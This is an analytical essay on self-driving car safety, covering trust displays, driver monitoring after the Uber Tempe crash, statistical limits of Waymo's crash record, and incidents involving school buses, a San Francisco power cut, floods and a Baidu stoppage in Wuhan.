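In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts (2026) put 20 people in a simulator and varied how accurately a display reflected the system's reliability. When the display was accurate, people made more correct decisions about whether to take over and trusted the system more. The improvement in decisions is the more useful result, because an inaccurate display might also raise trust.

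In an earlier experiment, *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) gave 34 people in a moving simulator notices that the system was less confident than usual. Drivers found the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, even when the notices matched the need to take over poorly. Fewer drivers responded late when the match was good. When it was poor and drivers couldn't see why the car might drift out of its lane, they were least likely to take over before it did, and some responded later. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect.

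False warnings are hard to avoid because real failures are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car meets 10,000 road users in a month and would mishandle one of them. A warning that appears in 95% of the dangerous cases and 0.1% of the others would produce about ten false warnings for every true one. A driver who learns to ignore the warnings is responding sensibly to their record, but will probably ignore the true ones too.

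Displays can also change trust without changing safety, or the reverse. Dikmen found that drivers adjusted their trust better when augmented-reality cues showed them what the car could sense, but the cues brought no major safety benefit. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, the accuracy of a talking assistant changed what drivers did but not how much they said they trusted the system, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. When the assistant explained itself only on request, drivers obeyed fewer requests to take over if 67% of its information was accurate than if all of it was.

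In *From awareness to intent* (2026), a simulator experiment with 48 people, displaying what the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the scene the most, while displaying its planned manoeuvre did more to calibrate their trust. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that sharing the car's view of the situation made drivers switch the automation off less often without slowing their response when they had to take over. Fewer interventions are an improvement only if the ones drivers no longer made were unnecessary.

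Pedestrians see a car's display for only a few seconds. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes an experiment that showed them how confident an automated vehicle was, and they trusted it more when the displayed confidence was high. Twelve participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, while eight said they would trust it less. A company that wanted pedestrians' trust would therefore have a reason to display high confidence, whether or not it was justified.

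Even an accurate display can show only the uncertainty that the software can measure. A planner that has learned to slow for a brick building may compute low uncertainty while it drives towards a pedestrian on another street. Uber's software did produce a useful sign of trouble when it changed its classification of Herzberg several times in about four seconds. Engineers could have used those changes to trigger a warning, though this would have caused more false alarms. The warning would have had to be audible, since the operator was looking at the console.

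### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring tries to keep people attentive however much they trust the car. The Tempe car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. This change let Uber run more cars, but it removed someone who might have noticed Herzberg or the operator's phone.

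When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system also reports the lapse to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

A chime alone might not have saved Herzberg. The operator's last look down began about six seconds before impact, so a chime that sounded after three seconds would have left her about three more. The NTSB calculated that she had to be braking at full force about two seconds before impact to stop in time. She would have had about one second to look up, understand the scene and brake, while drivers in the Japanese experiment typically needed more than two seconds just to begin taking over.

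Earlier chimes would have been more useful. In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least three seconds. A monitor with a three-second threshold would have chimed during each of those seven looks, and a supervisor who acted on the reports from her earlier trips might have stopped her from watching the phone at all.

But cameras measure where people look, which only partly shows whether they are paying attention. In the Japanese experiment, drivers who scanned the road in a more orderly way reported less mind-wandering, but their glance patterns accounted for only 11–13% of the differences between them. A monitor that tracks only gaze direction will not alert a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

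## What Waymo's crash record can establish

A driverless car has no supervisor to train or monitor, but its passengers can consider how often cars like it hurt people. If that happens very rarely over hundreds of millions of miles, hidden shortcuts and unfaithful explanations may matter less than they seemed to. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the only American robotaxi operator that has driven enough miles and published enough data for anyone to check this.

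Passengers can't take enough rides to measure a robotaxi's crash rate themselves. In October 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described five basically flawless robotaxi rides in San Francisco in Understanding Robots, and argued that even 100 such rides would reveal little. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reports that human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. If a ride is five miles long, an average driver would complete 100 rides without such a crash 99.8% of the time. A driver with ten times the crash rate would do so 98% of the time, so 100 smooth rides would barely help a passenger distinguish between the two.

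Lee also discounted his Zoox and Tesla rides because Zoox drove only to about a dozen destinations it had picked, and Tesla had a safety driver at the wheel. He thinks only a large driverless service produces data good enough to judge.

### The arithmetic of rare deaths

Let λ be the number of deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

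e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that it was impossible to prove safety this way before releasing the cars.

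They were right about the order of events. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but with paying passengers.

Any death raises the bound. With k deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes a, the mean of a Poisson distribution that gives k or fewer events 5% of the time. The last column applies this to the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo reports through June 2026.

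| Deaths | a | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million | Upper bound at 271.3 million miles, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 2.86 |

Waymo would have fallen just short in June even with a perfect record, which it does not have. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), the transport writer David Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, used these figures to calculate Waymo's death rate and told Zipper that it was higher than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death.

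Two events can't support that conclusion, because they are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The two rates also count different things. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, while the national rate counts each death once, even if three vehicles collided. A fairer benchmark is how often a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash. The figures in Teoh and colleagues give 4,895 involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, for the same cities, excluding freeways.

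At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had about six fatal involvements. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in three crashes through June that involved a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. Average human drivers would have had a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal involvements over that distance, and a 15% chance of three or fewer. This is encouraging, but both probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts that the mileage is still too low for conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

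One fatal crash could determine whether Waymo meets that standard. With two fatal crashes, it would need about 286 million miles to show that it beats the benchmark of 2.2. It would need 352 million with three and 415 million with four. If the fleet has kept up its spring pace, it passed 350 million miles in November. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries.

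Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, therefore wants far more driving before anyone claims that robotaxis save lives. He puts the figure at a billion miles in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, and Zipper reports an estimate of about two billion. With up to five deaths in a billion miles, the upper bound on the death rate would still be below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it would require observing about 96 deaths.

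### Injuries, and the choice of human driver

Injuries are common enough to count now. Three groups have compared Waymo with human drivers, and each chose its humans differently.

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeway crashes and gives the most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the benchmark's count of injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported, but makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

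Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government. To make these reports comparable with police data, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared the Waymo driverless crashes in that group with all police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

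The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Claims depend more on who was at fault than crash counts do. A second comparison, with human drivers of recent cars, helps separate the benefit of the software from that of a modern vehicle.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
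| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re, all human drivers | 25 million | 92% fewer bodily injury claims |
| Swiss Re, drivers of recent cars | 25 million | 90% fewer bodily injury claims |

The nearly equal figures of 82% and 81% rest on very different estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is higher because it concentrates on busy streets and allows for unreported crashes. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes, including any in which someone only alleges an injury.

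The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the method, but Waymo has a lower crash rate even when the least favourable figures from the two studies are combined. Waymo's own count is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 55% below the lower human benchmark of 1.49 across all the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied. This comparison also counts minor injuries against Waymo that human drivers would not have reported.

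Empty cars explain part of Waymo's lower injury rate. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, 31 involved a Waymo with no occupants to injure. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

Most of the remaining crashes seem to result from other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. This fits Waymo's breakdown, in which injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96% but front-to-rear injury crashes are down only 48%.

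Waymo's counting rules may miss some of the harm that odd behaviour causes. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. In one crash that Understanding AI describes, a Waymo had stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If driverless cars cause such crashes more often than human drivers do, the comparison makes driverless cars look safer than they are.

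Outsiders have limited means of checking this. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that it would be better if outsiders repeated some of the company's analyses. The IIHS study has since partly done this, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles.

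The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries on these streets, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person or a professional. One report concluded that robotaxis would do worse than New York's existing for-hire drivers, which Miller (2026) calls simply wrong. Waymo says there is no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers that would allow a proper comparison.

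### From serious injuries to deaths

Waymo's most impressive figure is three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. This 95% reduction doesn't establish that deaths have fallen by as much, because the share of these crashes that are fatal may differ between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS data together suggest that roughly one in ten is fatal among human drivers. If the two fatal crashes that Zipper counted are among Waymo's three, its share is two in three. Three crashes are far too few to establish a share, however, and Waymo did not directly cause either death.

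A difference in either direction is plausible. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make a given crash deadlier. In the IIHS sample, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had someone unbelted. On the other hand, Waymo's cars have no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. When the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company's own simulator and covers only situations that human drivers had already got into.

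### New streets and new weather

All these results come from a few cities. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, all places where it rarely snows. Liu points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody had the mileage data to adjust for speed limits or time of day.

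Waymo's expansion tests whether its results carry over to new places. Waymo (2026) reports that its performance held up as it added airports, connected its Bay Area service and grew in Atlanta, where injury crashes were 86% below the benchmark over 5.4 million miles. The Atlanta result is good evidence about common injuries, but only in one more warm city.

Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence about serious crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta through June, meaning it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none. A company that enters ten new cities could report no serious-injury crashes in several of them for the first few months without being any safer than local drivers.

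Waymo's safety in snow is harder to judge from its crash record because almost none of the recorded miles were driven in snow. A bad first winter in one northern city would also barely change its overall crash rate.

### Which software has the record?

Waymo's software also changes as it accumulates miles, so the 271.3 million miles combine many versions, some no longer in use. Waymo defends combining them by saying that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Liu doubts that it makes sense to compare the combined record of versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, since an update might add a dangerous defect overnight.

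Subtracting Waymo's published figures through March from those through June gives a rough picture of the newest quarter. The counts below are calculated from the company's percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| | Through March | April to June | Human drivers, April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 220.6 million | 50.7 million | same distance |
| Injury crashes | 156 | 27 | 161 |
| Airbag crashes | 66 | 14 | 66 |
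| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The newest software thus had about 83% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, much like its predecessors. (The zero in the last row is less certain, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it obtains the police report, and recent reports are the likeliest to be missing.)

Koopman's proposal is therefore practical for common injuries. The fleet has about nine injury crashes a month, so an update that tripled them would be hard to miss within a few weeks, although people would have been hurt by then. But resetting the odometer every quarter would leave almost no deaths to analyse, since human drivers would have only about one fatal involvement in 50.7 million miles.

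Waymo's human support can change as well as its software. Its cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include how much human help the cars get. The crash record reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together. If the fleet grew faster than the staff, past miles would be a poorer guide to future ones even if the software stayed the same.

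### Carrying old miles forward

Lee describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which a company should show that its cars are safe before it runs a large service, but can only show this by running one. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a formal way to manage this. The company starts small and extends its service in stages. Before each stage, assessors use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the chance of a mishap during that stage. They base the calculation on their confidence in the cars' safety before any driving and the number of miles driven since without a mishap, and they assume the worst about anything their beliefs leave open.

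A simplified version with invented figures shows how it works. Assessors have examined the software and are 90% sure that it is so good that its risk of a mishap is negligible. If they are wrong, they have no idea how bad it is, so it might have any mishap rate q. After n miles without a mishap, the probability of one in the next t miles is

P = 0.1e^(−qn)(1 − e^(−qt)) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−qn)).

The worst value of q lies between the extremes, because a very high q would probably have shown up in the first n miles, and with a very low q the next t miles would probably be safe. Putting that worst value into the formula gives an upper limit on the risk.

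| Length of the next stage | Highest probability of a mishap |
|---|---|
| a tenth of the miles already driven | 0.4% |
| equal to the miles already driven | 2.6% |
| ten times the miles already driven | 7.3% |
| any length, with no miles driven yet | 10% |

Mileage affects the ceiling only through the ratio of future to past miles. A company that doubles its total mileage at every stage therefore faces the same 2.6% ceiling each time. It can lower the ceiling only by expanding more slowly or starting with better grounds for confidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same pattern for a related model.

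The formula assumes that q stays the same, but an update may change it. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) deals with a car that has changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that such arguments apply old evidence to the changed car by assuming that the change was an improvement.

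How sure the assessors are of that assumption makes a great difference. Suppose they are 95% sure that an update has made the car no more dangerous, and assume the worst, a certain mishap, if it has. For a stage as long as all the driving so far, the ceiling becomes

0.95 × 2.6% + 5% ≈ 7.5%.

Two-thirds of this comes from doubt about the update. Only tests of the new version or miles driven with it can reduce that part, no matter how many miles were driven with the old software.

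Strigini (2025) makes the same point about aircraft. If 90% of new certified airliner models had an accident probability of one in ten million per flight, and the other 10% had one in a hundred, a passenger on a brand-new model would face a risk of about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk would come from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. Certifiers can be wrong even after thorough checks, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

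The method has a weakness at the start, before the cars have driven any miles, because the ceiling then depends entirely on the assessors' judgment. If they are 90% confident when they should be only 60% confident, the public faces more risk than the assessors calculated. Moving to a new city has the same effect as a software update, because the same software may have a different q on unfamiliar streets.

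### The fleet and the unusual moment

Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo across Phoenix on an ordinary evening has good evidence that she is less likely to be in an injury crash than she would be with an average human driver. She can rely on that evidence without knowing how the car makes its decisions.

The amount of evidence falls quickly as her situation becomes less ordinary. The rule of three applies to encounters as well as to miles. If the fleet has met a particular situation 30 times without hurting anyone, the upper bound on the chance of an injury next time is about 3/30, or one in ten, however many million miles it has driven elsewhere. Waymo could do this calculation from its recordings, but outsiders can't, because the company publishes its crashes by type of collision and not by the situation the car was in.

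Researchers are working on evidence that fits the situation better. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updating it as evidence arrives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) argues that dangerous events are so rare that observing enough of them in ordinary driving would take billions of miles, and proposes directly assessing how a vehicle behaves towards other traffic. Both approaches cover only situations that someone has thought of in advance.

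Waymo has had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian where human drivers would have had 93, so whatever cues its software uses work well on the streets where it has driven. The record can't show whether the software relies on shortcuts that would fail elsewhere. Crash counts also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

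## Robotaxis in school-bus stops, power cuts and floods

A school bus in the United States flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers normally have to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

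The car hit nobody. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week. This mileage concerned NHTSA because it meant similar incidents had probably happened before.

### A rule about buses and a new release

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA to recall 3,067 cars. The software had long included a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road.

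A careful driver also tries not to block a bus, but would not put that ahead of waiting for children. A passenger who had watched a Waymo wait for a school bus in August would reasonably have expected the same in October, with no way of knowing that the software had changed. Waymo's engineers knew about the rule and the new predictions. If they had run the new release through enough simulated school-bus stops, they might have found the fault before the public did.

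| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First case that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the correction |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A corrected car passes a school bus in Austin |
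| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction worked |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, there was about one citation for every 1,200 encounters during the seven weeks in which the citations occurred. The true violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation and not every bus a car meets has stopped for children. Still, a bus driver could have watched Waymos behave properly for months without seeing the fault.

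Violations continued after the correction. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 cases that Austin's school district had documented by late November. The district had counted 23 by the end of January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the new release, the fault named in the recall can't have caused them.

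The Austin case of 12 January had a different cause. The NTSB reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver passed while it waited for a reply. A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it.

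In this case the car stopped correctly and requested help, but the person helping it gave a wrong answer. It would have looked like the same fault as before to a bystander. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented that mistake. Only Waymo could know how often its assistants gave wrong answers.

NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports the agency's finding that most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

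### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. An experienced driver would have predicted this behaviour, and the cars mostly followed it. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

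But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported figures from a city hearing in March 2026. Just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they came to a standstill 1,593 times. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. (SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stoppages with cars.)

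A queue of this kind can form suddenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 assistants are free to help in San Francisco and each request takes five minutes, so together they can answer four a minute. If three requests arrive each minute, the staff can keep up. If six arrive, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour for help. The cars are driving the same way as before, but doubling the number of requests has turned a short wait into one long enough to block a junction.

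A car's chance of getting through a junction with no working traffic lights therefore depended partly on how many other Waymos needed help at the same time. Passengers and city officials could not have learned this by watching the cars in a small power cut, but Waymo could have estimated the effect from how many staff it had, how often its cars sent requests for help, and how long each request took to answer.

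The stoppages did harm without causing a collision. According to SFCTA, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that the company may then need to move certain cars before others, which is difficult if its software and staff treat each car separately.

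Missy Cummings wants federal rules requiring backup staff for such emergencies. Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Both spoke to Reuters, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

### Slowing for water without stopping

The flood fault was much older than the school-bus fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. Claims Journal (2026) reported that floodwater swept a Waymo into a creek in San Antonio that month. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers software going back to March 2022.

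Seeing a Waymo slow down for a puddle would not have shown whether it would stop for deep water, because a car that never stopped for water on fast roads would slow down too. As with the ball in the road, people would probably have assumed more than they had seen, in this case that the car was judging the depth and would stop if the water was too deep. A long driving record doesn't help much either, because few of its miles involve deep water on a fast road.

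Waymo left the cause blank in its filing, so outsiders don't know why the software kept the car moving. The designers may have wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic, or the software's depth estimate may have been too uncertain. Since the software had detected the water, engineers could have tested beforehand what it would do next, for example by simulating floods of different depths.

Waymo responded on the day of the incident by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, while it worked on the software. A month later, a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta and another empty Waymo car got stuck. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding came before any official flash-flood advisory. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast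 would predict.

Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in Atlanta, said in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that her robotaxi got past one pool of water without trouble but didn't slow down as much as she expected at the second. Her experience at the first pool had taught her little about how the car would handle the next one. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and four Texas cities that week.

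Waymos also had trouble with water in San Francisco on 18 November, when the city centre had nearly as much rain as it usually gets in the whole month. Waymo had reduced its fleet because of the forecast, but at least five cars still got stuck, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The difference matters for trust, because a car that decides not to enter deep water may be right to stop, even if it stops somewhere inconvenient.

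Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," it said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service is a sensible way to deal with a known limit and does not require passengers to understand the software, but it works only for dangers that someone can foresee in time.

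### A mass stoppage in Wuhan

Robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped together on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. A police officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 of the Apollo Go cars were affected. Some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries.

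The likely cause was a lost connection to Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. This explanation comes from 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report that also says several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a specific cause when it resumed limited service in August.

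If the explanation is right, people could hardly have foreseen the stops from the cars' earlier driving, because the rule had no effect while the connection worked. Baidu's engineers would have known that the rule existed and that many cars could lose the connection at once. Stopping may be the safest response for one faulty car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping on busy ring roads create a new danger.

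### What an update changes

A company can correct a fault in all its cars at once, which no one can do with human drivers. Waymo updated every car with its school-bus correction less than three weeks after deciding on it, and restricted driving near floods within a day.

But the school-bus fault itself spread through an update, an unpleasant surprise for anyone who had learned to expect the cars to wait. After the power cut, Waymo changed the cars' behaviour again, giving them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of cars waiting for remote staff. But a driver who learned in December that Waymos hesitate at dark junctions, and who now expects to go first, may find one moving out in front of him.

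People complained about Waymo's cars both during the power cut and around school buses. During the power cut, a San Francisco resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. He told Fortune (2025) that his Uber driver had to swerve through them and seemed extremely frustrated. Atlanta's school district advised its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop. Both the Atlanta and Austin districts asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and by December it had refused Austin's request.

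Waymo can't satisfy these people by making its cars generally bolder or more cautious. A car should stay stopped for a school bus, but doing so in front of an ambulance may be disastrous. A car also has to weigh one danger against another. In July 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Someone who knew only that a car had become more decisive could not have predicted how it would drive in any of these situations.

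### Errors that coincide

Human drivers make mistakes for many separate reasons, so their errors tend to be spread out. Cars that share software, remote staff and a connection to the same computers are more likely to fail together. Let n be the number of cars in an area, p the chance that each one gets stuck, and ρ the correlation between any two cars' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number stuck is np, whatever the correlation. Its variance, a measure of how widely the number varies, is

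np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to 800 cars, each with an invented 2% chance of getting stuck. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation between cars | Average number stuck | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 16 | 112 |

With no correlation, the city can plan for about 16 stuck cars and will almost never see 40. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 makes the number far less predictable. With a correlation of 1, the city will usually see none, but on one occasion in 50 all 800 will be stuck. The average is the same in every row, so a passenger concerned only with her own trip might not care which row applies, but an ambulance dispatcher would.

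Human drivers sometimes fail together too. Ice makes many of them skid on the same morning, and in the Austin case five human drivers passed the same bus within a short time, perhaps partly because they saw others do it. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully in San Francisco, so they did not all fail together either. The difference between robotaxis and human drivers is one of degree, but it grows as a company adds cars without adding independent ways for them to get help.

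### How human drivers compare

Waymo usually responds to criticism by saying that human drivers do worse. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were better than people around school buses. He pointed out in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Austin's human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year.

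That comparison depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus. Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin in roughly half a school year, during which human drivers would have had about 5,000 at the old rate. Waymo's cars therefore did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Peña did not give their share. The district had also reduced violations by human drivers, which raises the share Waymo would need.

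Human drivers also contributed to the gridlock in San Francisco, which Waymo attributed mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. At the hearing, its representatives cited a large reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers, and accepted responsibility for poor communication with the city that evening. The crash figures help show whether Waymo makes the city safer overall, but they don't address the problem of robotaxis blocking fire crews.

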